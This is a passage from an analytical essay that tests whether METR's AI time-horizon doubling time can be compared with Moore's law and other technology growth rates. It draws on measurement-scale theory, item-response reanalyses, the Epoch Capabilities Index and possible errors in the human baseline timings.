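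### Published comparisons with Moore's law

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, chart the doubling times of several AI measures next to Moore's law. The measures cover technical performance, research and development, and investment. O'Neill and colleagues estimate each doubling time by fitting an exponential curve and give 95% confidence intervals. They conclude that AI is growing far faster than traditional technologies, but their chart compares it only with Moore's law.

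The chart avoids the problem of mixed rates by showing doubling times. In the text, O'Neill and colleagues convert the seven-month doubling time for task difficulty to an annual growth rate of over 200%, which is correct as a compounded rate. A reader who compared this number with the patent list would wrongly rank AI agents second.

Some measures in the chart are not improvement rates in the sense used by the technology lists. For example, the computation used to train leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, a continuous rate of 139% to 166%, but it can rise simply because developers spend more. Computation per dollar would match the lists better, since it separates technical progress from larger budgets.

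Model size is closer to a conventional figure of merit because, as in a record of falling costs, the result stays fixed while one of the inputs shrinks. O'Neill and colleagues report that the smallest model able to solve a difficult technical challenge has halved in size every three months. At 277% a year, this measure has improved faster than the time horizon and any domain on the patent list.

O'Neill and colleagues also extend the seven-month trend to 2030, using horizons at 80% success. They describe the resulting AI systems as roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5, but caution that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. These figures are ratios of task lengths, and a task 200 times as long may not require 200 times the capability.

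METR, AI Digest and the New York Times also compared the time horizon only with Moore's law. Improving faster than Moore's law is less rare than the law's reputation suggests, because 201 domains, or 11% of the patent list, improve faster than chips.

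## Testing whether the doubling time depends on the scale chosen

At METR's original pace, the time horizon doubles every seven months, but its square root doubles only every 14 months, because the horizon has to quadruple before its square root doubles. Someone who reported progress in square roots of minutes would get half the growth rate from the same tasks, models and results. AI agents could rank lower among technologies as a result, so the ranking is informative only if there is a good reason to count in minutes.

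### Scales that support a growth rate

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) contains the best-known classification of scales, which sorts them by which changes to the numbers leave their information intact. Stevens was responding to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that had debated for seven years, without agreeing, whether human sensation can be measured. The committee's main example was a loudness scale that he had helped invent.

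| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | Examples | Supports a percentage growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any relabelling | football players' numbers | no |
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | hardness of minerals | no |
| Interval | multiplying by a constant, adding a constant | temperature in Celsius, calendar dates | no |
| Ratio | multiplying by a constant | length, weight, periods of time | yes |

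Warming from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius looks like a doubling, but in Fahrenheit it is a rise from 50 to 68, or 36%. The percentage depends on where each scale puts its zero. A ratio scale has a true zero, so only the unit is open to choice. If q grows as q(0) × exp(kt) and a new unit multiplies every value by a, then

a × q(t) = (a × q(0)) × exp(kt).

The starting value changes, but k stays the same. METR's horizons therefore have the same doubling time in seconds, minutes or working weeks.

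### What powers and logarithms do to the rate

Raising the quantity to a power p does change the rate:

q(t)^p = q(0)^p × exp(pkt).

The continuous rate becomes pk, and the doubling time becomes T / p. The table applies this conversion to METR's 196-day estimate and shows where each version would rank among Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Continuous rate | Rank |
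|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon squared | 98 days | 258% | 1st |
| Horizon | 196 days | 129% | 1st |
| Square root | 392 days | 65% | 2nd |
| Cube root | 588 days | 43% | 5th |
| Tenth root | 5.4 years | 13% | 6th |

The rank falls slowly because few technologies on that list improve quickly. On the patent list by Singh and colleagues, AI agents would still improve faster than at least 88% of domains if progress were measured by the square root or cube root of the task horizon, but they would be only just above the median with the tenth root. AI agents would match the rate of the 1975 version of Moore's law with a root between the third and the fourth.

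The choice of power affects comparisons with other technologies but not comparisons within one series, so it doesn't change the evidence that progress has sped up. The growth rate since 2023, 193% a year, is one and a half times the long-run rate of 129%, and halving both rates leaves that ratio unchanged.

Taking the logarithm has a more drastic effect, because it turns exponential growth into a straight line. At METR's original pace, the base-2 logarithm of the horizon rises by one every seven months, so it has no fixed doubling time. Measured in minutes, this logarithm rose from 1.8 for GPT-4 to 8.3 for Claude Opus 4.5, a 4.6-fold increase. Measured in seconds, it rose from 7.7 to 14.2, a 1.8-fold increase. Only the difference, 6.5, is the same in both units, so the logarithm of the horizon is an interval scale.

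The logarithm of anything that grows exponentially, such as the number of transistors on a chip, rises in a straight line, so a straight line for AI task horizons doesn't show that AI progress is "really" linear. If we take the logarithm for every technology on a list, the slopes are the continuous growth rates, and the ranking doesn't change.

### Task length and capability

Task length, measured in minutes of human time, is on a ratio scale, so an eight-hour task is twice as long as a four-hour task in any unit. METR's doubling time is therefore a valid growth rate for the length of task that agents complete with a 50% success rate. It does not establish that each doubling is an equal gain in capability.

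Stevens offered a test that separates the two claims. If a scale still serves its purpose after its values are squared or cubed, it is not even an interval scale. Squared horizons would not work as task lengths, because an agent with a 60-minute horizon would get a value of 3,600, which is not the length of task it can handle. But the squared values would still rank the agents correctly by capability, and capability has no agreed definition that they would contradict. Without further evidence, the horizon measures task length on a ratio scale and capability only on an ordinal one.

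Treating capability as proportional to minutes also has an odd consequence. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than twice its estimate for Opus 4.5, so that one update would have added more capability than all earlier AI research combined. Any exponential trend has this property, since each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip also adds as many as all the previous doublings together. But the example suggests treating equal ratios of minutes, rather than equal differences, as equal steps in capability. The task results can show whether these steps are equally hard for AI agents.

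### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian checked this with the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. They wrote an AI's chance of success p on a task with human time t as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log2 t).

Here α is the AI's ability, f converts human time into difficulty, and β sets how strongly difficulty lowers the odds of success. METR's standard fit uses a straight line for f. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline and required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer. All the AIs share the same f and β.

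Their second model comes from item-response theory, the branch of statistics that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of test questions together. It gives each task its own difficulty. The time humans take predicts part of this difficulty, and the rest varies between the 79 task families and between tasks in the same family. The model also allows for similar results when an AI repeats a task. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

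Nguyen and Fithian compared the models by fitting each one to four fifths of the task families and scoring its predictions on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every family had been used for testing. Both new models scored better than the straight-line version on all twelve measures, but for most individual AIs the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line for most task lengths, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that took people longer were barely harder for AIs.

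An AI's horizon is the human time at which its ability just matches the difficulty, so in a flat stretch a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that difficulty rises by 0.2 units per doubling of human time inside the flat stretch and by one unit outside it. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, inside the flat stretch, takes 3.3 doublings, so ability would have to rise by 0.66 units. Going from 30 minutes to five hours also takes 3.3 doublings, but ability would have to rise by 3.3 units, five times as much. Nguyen and Fithian likewise conclude that the jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to five hours.

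The new models mainly change the estimates for six AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some of them outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves nearly coincide. The long-run doubling time is therefore fairly insensitive to the choice of model. The estimates for the period since 2023 are more sensitive because they start with GPT-4, whose 3.5-minute horizon lies in the flat stretch. Estimates of growth during 2025 are less sensitive, since the leading AIs already had horizons of an hour or more.

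### Predictiveness and comparability

Nguyen and Fithian argue that human time must meet two conditions before a longer horizon can indicate greater capability. The first, predictiveness, is that human time predicts how difficult tasks are for AIs. The second, comparability, is that multiplying human time by a given factor adds the same difficulty everywhere on the scale.

When the time a task takes humans poorly predicts whether AI will succeed at it, a small improvement in AI can look large, as it did on the occupational tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied. On METR's software tasks, human time predicts success well overall but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes. This also makes horizons harder to compare across the scale, since a tenfold increase reflects less improvement in that range than elsewhere.

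The same could happen with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's data stop at about 30 hours, and they see no reason why difficulty must keep rising in a straight line after that. It could flatten again or steepen, and a model that assumes a straight line would not show the change. METR's 3.6-month doubling time relies partly on the longer tasks in TH2, so it extends beyond the range Nguyen and Fithian checked.

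Difficulty scales may also not be comparable over time, because new training methods might make some kinds of task easier much faster than others, changing the order of difficulty. *CurveShift* (2026) tests whether the relationship between difficulty and success kept its shape when reasoning models arrived. It also notes that estimating difficulty from AIs' own results is circular when the aim is to learn how capability relates to difficulty. Measuring difficulty by how long people take on the tasks avoids this circularity.

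### Ability without minutes

Another option is to plot the ability α directly. Nguyen and Fithian call it Rasch ability, after a standard item-response model. It has no natural zero or unit, because adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves every predicted success rate unchanged.

To compare these abilities with METR's chart, they converted each one into minutes with the formula 2^(u + vα), choosing the constants u and v to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The converted values matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and visibly more closely than did the horizons from the model that had produced the abilities.

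This is because when f is a straight line, the logarithm of the horizon is α / β, which is ability on a different scale. The ability estimate uses results on every task, so one flat stretch doesn't change it much. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may have been measuring Rasch ability without intending to. If f bends, they would no longer call METR's estimates time horizons, though they still consider them valuable.

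This finding makes the comparability problem less serious for METR's published chart. If the chart effectively shows ability, equal steps on it represent nearly equal steps in ability, even across the flat stretch.

But the finding also shows how much the growth rate depends on human time. Ability has risen roughly linearly, and the formula converts that rise into exponential growth in the horizon. Halving v would replace the horizon with its square root and double the doubling time. Because v comes from matching ability to minutes, the AIs' results alone can't determine it.

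The flat stretch leaves some room to choose a different scale. METR's tasks range from about one second to 30 hours, or 16.7 doublings, and 3.9 of these lie between 2 and 30 minutes. If those 3.9 doublings added no difficulty, each of the other 12.8 would add about 1.3 times as much as a straight line implies. Counting progress in these harder doublings would lower the long-run growth rate from 129% to about 99% a year. AI agents would still rank first on the lists of measured rates, ahead of Lienhard's 92% for computers.

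Specialists disagree about whether ability is measured on an interval scale. Wright, in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, argues that Rasch measurement produces one. In the Rasch model, a given gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, so equal gains mean the same thing across tasks. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) reports the opposing view that transforming the estimated abilities in any way that preserves their order gives an equally valid model. The transformed model needs a different success curve, but it predicts the same results.

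The odds of success on a fixed set of tasks could also serve as a figure of merit, since they have a true zero and can double, for example from 1 to 2. With METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length and 1.86 doublings of the horizon a year, the odds grow at a continuous rate of 112% a year, compared with 129% for the horizon. The gap is much wider on the occupational tasks, where the odds grow about 36% a year and the horizon grows 308%.

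### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a capability scale with no connection to human time. It builds on the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which places models and benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

score = σ(a × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI estimates all of these from published and internal test results, then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. An increase from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on the steeper ARC-AGI.

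According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the ECI scale is linear, so 10 points should be equally impressive at any level. At best, this makes the ECI an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful but ratios are not. GPT-5's score of 150 is 19% higher than GPT-4's 126, but if Epoch AI had set its two reference models at 30 and 50, the scores would be 50 and 26, a difference of 91%. The ECI therefore has no doubling time, and nobody can rank its growth against that of quantities measured in watts or dollars.

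Epoch AI reports that since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Over the same period, METR's time horizon curves sharply upwards on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic axis it looks similar to the ECI. Epoch AI found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts for both the ECI and the logarithm of the horizon.

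When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. More recent scores suggest fewer points per doubling. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the ECI rose by 23.8 points while the horizon doubled 6.5 times. That is 3.7 points per doubling, which implies a doubling time of 3.1 months. METR's recent estimates of 3.6 and 4.3 months fall within this range, but the ECI can't confirm them independently because the conversion from points to doublings is based on METR's horizons.

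The size of the speed-up is a better test, since it doesn't depend on which power of the horizon is used or where Epoch AI sets its reference points. Epoch AI found that progress on the ECI accelerated by 90% in April 2024, compared with 40% for METR's horizon in October 2024. If the two measures tracked the same ability perfectly, these numbers would agree. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 also have almost identical ECI scores, but METR's horizon for Opus 4.5 is 50% longer.

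### How engineers choose a power

Physical measures also leave some choice about which power of a quantity to use. A chip designer can describe progress by the number of transistors on a given area or by the width w of the smallest features. If a transistor's length and width both shrink in proportion to w, its area is proportional to w², and the number that fit is proportional to 1 / w². When that number doubles every two years, 1 / w doubles every four, so the continuous growth rate is 35% a year for the number of transistors and 17% for 1 / w.

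The same choice would halve the chips' rate of 36.5%, moving them from the top eighth of the patent list to about level with robotics, at 18.5%. Such power relationships are common in engineering. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) models a device's performance as a design parameter raised to some power, and describes this as the most widely used form.

On a log-interval scale, values can be multiplied by a constant or raised to a power without losing information. Stevens added these scales to his classification and remarked in 1959 that apparently nobody had ever used them. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, reply that physics is full of such scales, and that physicists make them look like ratio scales by settling on particular powers.

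Their example is density. Suppose a balance shows only which of two containers of liquid is heavier. Ranking containers by density times volume gives the correct order, but so does ranking them by density squared times volume squared. Physicists use the first power of density because volume already has a natural scale, on which two litres and three litres make five. With volume on that scale, mass equals density times volume.

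Additivity is also a reason to measure chips by transistor count rather than feature width. Two identical chips have twice as many transistors as one, but their features are no narrower. Someone who wants twice the circuitry has to pay for twice the transistors, so the count is directly useful for budgets and designs. Feature width is still a valid measure for other purposes, such as deciding which manufacturing equipment to buy. Similarly, putting two identical batteries together leaves the energy per litre unchanged, but multiplying that figure by volume gives total energy, which does add up. Engineers therefore have reasons for using a particular power of a quantity, and those reasons depend on the purpose.

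Human time also adds up, so an hour of work followed by a second hour that builds on it makes a two-hour task. Agents' horizons can't be added this way, because two agents with one-hour horizons don't make an agent with a two-hour horizon. As with energy density, we need a law that relates the horizon to a quantity that can be added.

Ord's model of a constant failure rate provides one. If an agent with horizon h works through a project that would take a person L hours, and someone corrects each failure so that the work can continue, the expected number of failures is

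0.693 × L / h.

On a 40-hour project, an agent with a four-hour horizon fails about seven times, and one with an eight-hour horizon fails about three and a half times. Doubling the horizon halves the failures, so the first power of the horizon is the right scale for this purpose. Engineers use the same reasoning when they measure a machine's reliability by its average time between failures.

The law is less useful for predicting how much work an agent saves. Ord's model fits METR's data only roughly, and later failures may take longer to correct. METR explains that estimating research speedups from horizons would require measuring how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking results and writing code by hand. Until someone measures these times across a range of horizons, the exponent that links the horizon to labour saved is unknown.

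Market prices might provide a different scale. *Technological Parasitism* (Coccia, 2019) describes a method that infers a product's quality from what buyers pay for its features. For AI agents, one could replace the length of each task with the fee paid for it. But METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark with a price for each software task, so a horizon in dollars would mean little on such tasks.

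People could also judge directly how many times more capable one agent is than another, much as Stevens asked listeners to compare loudness. Narens and Luce say that the assumption that such judgements form a ratio scale has proved extremely difficult to defend.

The time horizon can therefore be raised to different powers, as physical measures can, and fewer established laws limit the choice. AI agents would lose first place on Lienhard's list if the right power were below about 0.7, and on Farmer and Lafond's if it were below 0.65. Reliability supports a power of one, the odds of success on METR's tasks correspond to about 0.87, and discounting the flat stretch entirely gives about 0.77. All three powers keep AI agents in first place for task completion, but none establishes a growth rate for capability in general. They also assume that human minutes measure the same thing for short and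 long tasks.

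## Testing human working time as a unit of measurement

How long a task takes a person depends on who does it, what they already know and which tools they use, so the time horizon depends on these too. The horizon's measured growth rate is reliable only if METR's timings are off by roughly the same factor for short and long tasks, and for old and new ones.

### How METR times a task

For TH1, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The baseliners had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They knew the field but not the particular task, so someone asked to fix a bug had to learn the program first.

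METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If three people need two, four and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours (the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8), while the ordinary average is 4.7. METR estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher across its tasks.

In TH1, METR relied on estimates of human working time for 21 of 169 tasks (12%). In TH1.1 the share is 29%, or about 66 of 228 tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian. The times are estimates for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (84%) and for about 40 of the 197 shorter tasks (about 20%).

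Most human times in TH2 are also estimates, as Faisal reports, and cost is an obvious reason. Two attempts at each of 50 forty-hour tasks would take 4,000 hours, more than one and a half times all the timed work for TH1. In TH1, people failed almost half of their attempts at tasks longer than a minute, so two successes per task could take 8,000 hours. The 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found thus depends heavily on estimated task lengths.

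### Contractors and maintainers

Kwa and colleagues also timed people making real changes to METR's software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, who already knew the code. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would.

An agent with a two-hour horizon in contractor time might therefore have a horizon of 7 to 24 minutes in maintainer time. If horizons double every seven months, agents would reach any given horizon 16 to 29 months later in maintainer time than in contractor time. Contractor time is a reasonable choice for METR, because an agent also starts without knowing the project. But a company that wants to know which of its employees' tasks an agent can do needs maintainer time.

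If contractors were slower by the same factor at every task length, switching to maintainer time would not change the doubling time. But knowing the code probably saves proportionally more time on short tasks. Suppose a contractor needs two hours to learn a program and then works as fast as a maintainer. A fix that takes the maintainer 15 minutes takes the contractor 2 hours 15 minutes, nine times as long, while a 40-hour project takes 42 hours. The project is 7.3 doublings longer than the fix in maintainer time but only 4.2 in contractor time, so the same agents' time horizon would grow much faster when measured in maintainer time.

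### How an error changes the doubling time

Suppose METR overestimates long tasks, and the overestimate grows by a factor c each time the recorded length grows tenfold. A tenfold increase in recorded length is then only a 10/c-fold increase in true length. On a logarithmic scale, true lengths grow by a fraction 1 − log₁₀(c) of the recorded growth, so

corrected doubling time = recorded doubling time / (1 − log₁₀ c).

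If c is 1.25, log₁₀ c is 0.097, and a seven-month doubling time becomes 7 / (1 − 0.097), or 7.8 months. The table applies the formula to other values of c. The second column shows how much the overestimate would grow between GPT-2's horizon of two seconds and o3's of 110 minutes.

| Growth of the overestimate per tenfold length (c) | Growth from 2 seconds to 110 minutes | Corrected doubling time | Continuous rate |
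|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same error at all lengths) | none | 7.0 months | 119% |
| 1.1 | 1.4-fold | 7.3 months | 114% |
| 1.25 | 2.2-fold | 7.8 months | 107% |
| 1.5 | 4.2-fold | 8.5 months | 98% |
| 2 | 11-fold | 10.0 months | 83% |

If c were about 1.7, AI agents would lose first place on Lienhard's list to computers, which improved by 92% a year. For that to happen, the overestimate would have to grow more than sixfold over the range in the table. Growth that large is hard to believe for tasks of up to two hours, because METR timed people on most of them.

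Larger errors are possible when nobody times the tasks. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, using annotators' guesses of how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models released in 2024. When METR's contractors did some of the easiest issues, they took longer than the annotators had guessed, while the guesses for harder issues were more accurate. Kwa and colleagues say this may explain the shorter doubling time. If it explained the whole difference, issues that spanned a tenfold range in contractor time would span roughly a hundredfold range in the annotators' guesses.

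Random errors do much less harm. The human time for any one task is imprecise, because METR has only three or four successful attempts for the average timed task of more than a minute, and people differ by a typical factor of 2.3 in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. With 3.5 successes, the standard error is a factor of about 1.6. But some estimates are too long and others too short, so the errors largely cancel across a hundred or more tasks. Including these errors widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14% and barely changed the doubling time.

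METR argues that even errors that grow with task length wouldn't affect the doubling time much, because its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. This argument is good for the long-run rate but poor for recent rates. Suppose METR has overestimated the length of tasks near Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 50%, so that the horizon is 213 minutes instead of 320. The doubling time between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5 would then rise from 187 to 196 days, or 5%. The doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, which are only nine months apart, would rise from 113 to 149 days, or 32%.

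METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a systematic error in the untimed long tasks could distort how much progress appears to have sped up in 2025. This concern applies more strongly to TH2's longer tasks.

Errors in the statistical analysis can have the same effect. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) described one such error. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling from the end of the trend.

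### Failed attempts and stronger baseliners

METR leaves out failed attempts because, it says, people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Leaving them out is a problem because failures were more common on longer tasks. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at tasks of up to 30 seconds (95%) and in 286 of 558 attempts at longer ones (51%).

If a person has a constant chance of finishing in each hour of work, and failed attempts last as long as successful ones, the expected time to finish is the total time spent, including on failures, divided by the number of successes. This simple correction would multiply the estimated lengths of the shortest tasks by 249/236, or 1.06, and those of the other tasks by 558/286, or 1.95.

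The correction therefore lengthens the longer tasks by a factor of 1.85 relative to the shortest, or 0.9 doublings. GPT-2's horizon is among the shortest tasks and o3's is among the longer ones, so the number of doublings between them rises from 11.7 to 12.6, and a seven-month doubling time falls to 6.5 months. This correction is probably too large, because an attempt abandoned over a technical fault is weak evidence of how long the task takes. ErnestScribbler's more careful treatment raised horizons by at most 47%, rather than 95%.

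If harder tasks had stronger baseliners, a bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test for, the effect would be in the same direction. METR acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners. If the underestimate of task length grew by a factor of 1.25 with every tenfold increase in length, a recorded doubling time of seven months would really be 6.4 months. METR could test for this bias by having the same people attempt both short and long tasks, which would separate their speed from the length of the task.

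People's failures also make it less clear what a fixed success rate means. On long tasks, an 80% horizon requires an agent to succeed more often than METR's baseliners did. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a LessWrong post, instead uses a horizon relative to human performance, and argues that METR's fixed success rates probably understate progress towards human level. The post acknowledges that these horizons are quite sensitive to the human data, but a stronger human baseline moved the estimated date at which agents reach human level only from early to late 2026.

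The horizon in the title is about 840,000 years. Nobody can time people on tasks of that length, so the number comes entirely from extending fitted curves. The estimated date is less uncertain because it depends on when the curves for agents and people meet, not on how far they extend afterwards.

### People who work with AI tools

The amount of work a person does in an hour can also change over the years. If METR timed its older tasks with people working without AI and its newer ones with people using it, the newer tasks would get shorter times than they would have under the old method, and METR would underestimate how fast the horizon grows.

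METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives an idea of the size of this effect. Researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

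By this measure, switching from one AI assistant to another shortens a task by 0.86 doublings. The horizon grew by 9.4 doublings from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to a 40-hour week, so an effect of this size at the long end would reduce the measured growth by about one doubling in ten. The pilot covered only one task, making a script faster, which suits AI well because a program can measure each attempt. Both groups had AI, so the difference from working without it could be larger.

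Timing people without AI is becoming harder. In an experiment using data from February to June 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the follow-up, many more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. The researchers could no longer reliably measure task times for developers who ran several agents at once.

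Baseliners who still agree to work without AI may differ from those METR hired in 2024, and people who rely on AI every day may become slower at working without it. METR can avoid these problems for old tasks by keeping the old timings. For new long tasks, it has to choose between unaided workers, who are increasingly hard to find, and assisted workers, who get more done per hour with each new model.

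### Light, calculation and reading

Economists have used human hours to measure technology before. William Nordhaus's *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996) calculates how long an average worker had to work to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light (a lumen-hour is one lumen for one hour). This took about 5.4 hours in 1800, with candles, and 0.00012 hours, or less than half a second, in 1992, with compact fluorescent lamps.

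This is a 45,000-fold improvement, or 5.6% a year. But part of it comes from measuring in hours of work, because an hour's pay also bought much more of everything else in 1992. In constant dollars, the price of light fell about 3,500-fold, or 4.2% a year. Rising real hourly pay therefore accounts for a quarter of the growth rate measured in hours.

Nordhaus's series is usable despite this because its hours measure only the price of light. Instruments measure the light itself, and wage records make it possible to separate cheaper light from higher pay. The time horizon uses human hours to measure the output, and METR has no unit like the lumen for checking whether a 40-hour task in TH2 is ten times as much work as a four-hour task in TH1.1.

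Computing is a closer precedent. Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) compares machines with a person calculating by hand, and finds that performance has improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. The larger factor is 45 times the smaller, but it implies a growth rate only 13% higher, because both amount to so many doublings.

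Nordhaus uses human calculating speed only as a baseline. If people calculated twice as fast as he assumed, every computer would be worth half as many human calculators, but the growth rate from one computer to the next would stay the same. Arithmetic also scales simply, since a thousand additions take a person about a thousand times as long as one. METR needs a separate human time for each task because it can't time a one-minute task and multiply by 480 to get the time for an eight-hour one. Its errors can therefore differ between short and long tasks.

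Nguyen and Fithian cite a precedent from education, the Lexile Framework for Reading, which American schools use to match children with books. It scores readers and texts on the same scale. A text's score depends on the length of its sentences and how common its words are, and a reader with the same score should understand about 75% of it. Expected comprehension falls to 50% if the text is 250 points harder and rises to 90% if it is 250 points easier.

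The time horizon works much like the Lexile scale, with task length in place of text difficulty and a 50% success rate in place of 75% comprehension. Each 250 Lexile points change the odds of comprehension by a factor of three. On METR's tasks, each doubling of length lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.6, so making a task 3.6 times as long also changes the odds by a factor of three. Lexile points therefore correspond to the logarithm of the horizon. A child who goes from 500 to 1,000 points has not become twice as good a reader, so a doubling time for Lexile scores would not be meaningful.

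Lexile scores are easier to reproduce than human times. Anyone with the formula can score a new book without recruiting readers and get the same result ten years later. METR has no formula for calculating human time from a task's description. Lexile scores also predict how well people will understand a text, whereas METR uses human times to predict how well machines will perform a task.

### Whether human time measures difficulty for a machine

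A task can take a person a long time for reasons that hardly matter to a computer. Suppose a calculation has 10,000 steps, each using the result of the one before. At ten seconds a step, a person needs about 28 hours, while a short program finishes almost instantly. METR's rule against tasks that people can trivially divide doesn't exclude this one, because nobody can start step 500 before finishing step 499. On a set of such tasks, an ordinary computer would have a very long time horizon.

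Conversely, a task that takes a person two minutes can be far harder for an AI than one that takes an hour. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with 122 minutes for the software tasks of TH1.

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that AI capability has no scale on which each step always means the same amount of improvement. We would need such a scale to say whether AI is improving exponentially or whether a new model was a big leap. In his view, every available measure, including human time, tracks something related to capability but not identical to it, and so can misrepresent how much capability has improved.

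METR also found fast exponential growth on many other benchmarks. A critic of METR's chart argues in Transformer, an AI news publication, that these results don't resolve the problem, because many of the human times are annotators' guesses, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of these benchmarks. If the benchmarks share the same errors, their agreement is weak evidence. The SWE-bench result supports the point about guesses, because guessed times may have halved the measured doubling time there.

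METR's main defence is that human time predicts success on the tasks in its set. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to models' average success rate against the logarithm of human time, with an R² of 0.83. Models also tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73, so difficulty is largely common to all of them. The fit benefits from the wide range of task lengths, from seconds to many hours. Within narrower ranges, such as 2 to 30 minutes, human time can predict success much less well.

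To examine what human time leaves out, Kwa and colleagues also scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel, has limited resources or takes place in a changing environment. Among tasks that took humans equally long, agents did worse on the messier ones, so human time is an incomplete measure of difficulty. But success rates rose at a similar pace on the more and less messy halves. If messiness mainly lowers success rates without slowing their growth, leaving it out has little effect on the estimated doubling time. However, even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so this comparison can't rule out slower progress on work that can't be scored that way.

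METR also replies by limiting its claim. Kwa and colleagues say that a time horizon is always relative to a domain, a set of tasks, and the skill and background knowledge of the people timed. This weakens the example of the long calculation, because nobody would choose such tasks to represent software engineering. Lewis's objection still applies to anyone who treats the doubling time as the growth rate of AI capability in general.

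If the claim is limited to METR's tasks, how METR chooses them matters more. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might be able to do in one or two years. It acknowledges that this focus could bias the selection, though it tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models. A 40-hour task that seemed at least a decade out of reach would be less likely to be included than one that seemed almost feasible. If METR's 40-hour tasks are only as hard for agents as typical 20-hour tasks, one of the 9.4 doublings since GPT-4 comes from the choice of tasks, and timing people more accurately would not reveal it.

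## Allowing for what each attempt costs

The time horizon doesn't account for the cost of each attempt, whereas many of the rates on the technology lists are for performance per unit of some resource. For example, a battery twice as large doesn't store more energy per litre, per kilogram or per dollar, but an agent may have a longer time horizon if it spends twice as much on each attempt.

If output grows at a continuous rate k and spending on it grows at a continuous rate c, output per dollar grows at k − c. For example, if a machine's speed grows at a continuous rate of 40% a year and its price at 15%, its speed per dollar grows at 25%. Comparing one technology's growth in output with another's growth in output per dollar overstates the first technology's relative progress if its costs are rising.

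Some records of technological progress don't divide performance by cost or any other resource. Lienhard tracked the accuracy of clocks and the depth of wells regardless of their cost, and Koh and Magee's measures include calculations per second and the power a line transmits multiplied by distance. The time horizon is most similar to these measures. Moore's count of components per chip did take cost into account, because he counted them at the circuit size where each component was cheapest.

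### Budgets in METR's tests

METR tests each model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work step by step. It picks the scaffold after trying the model on a small separate set of tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each task, with limits on time and tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes), and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens. The repeated runs don't lengthen the horizon, because METR doesn't keep only the best one.

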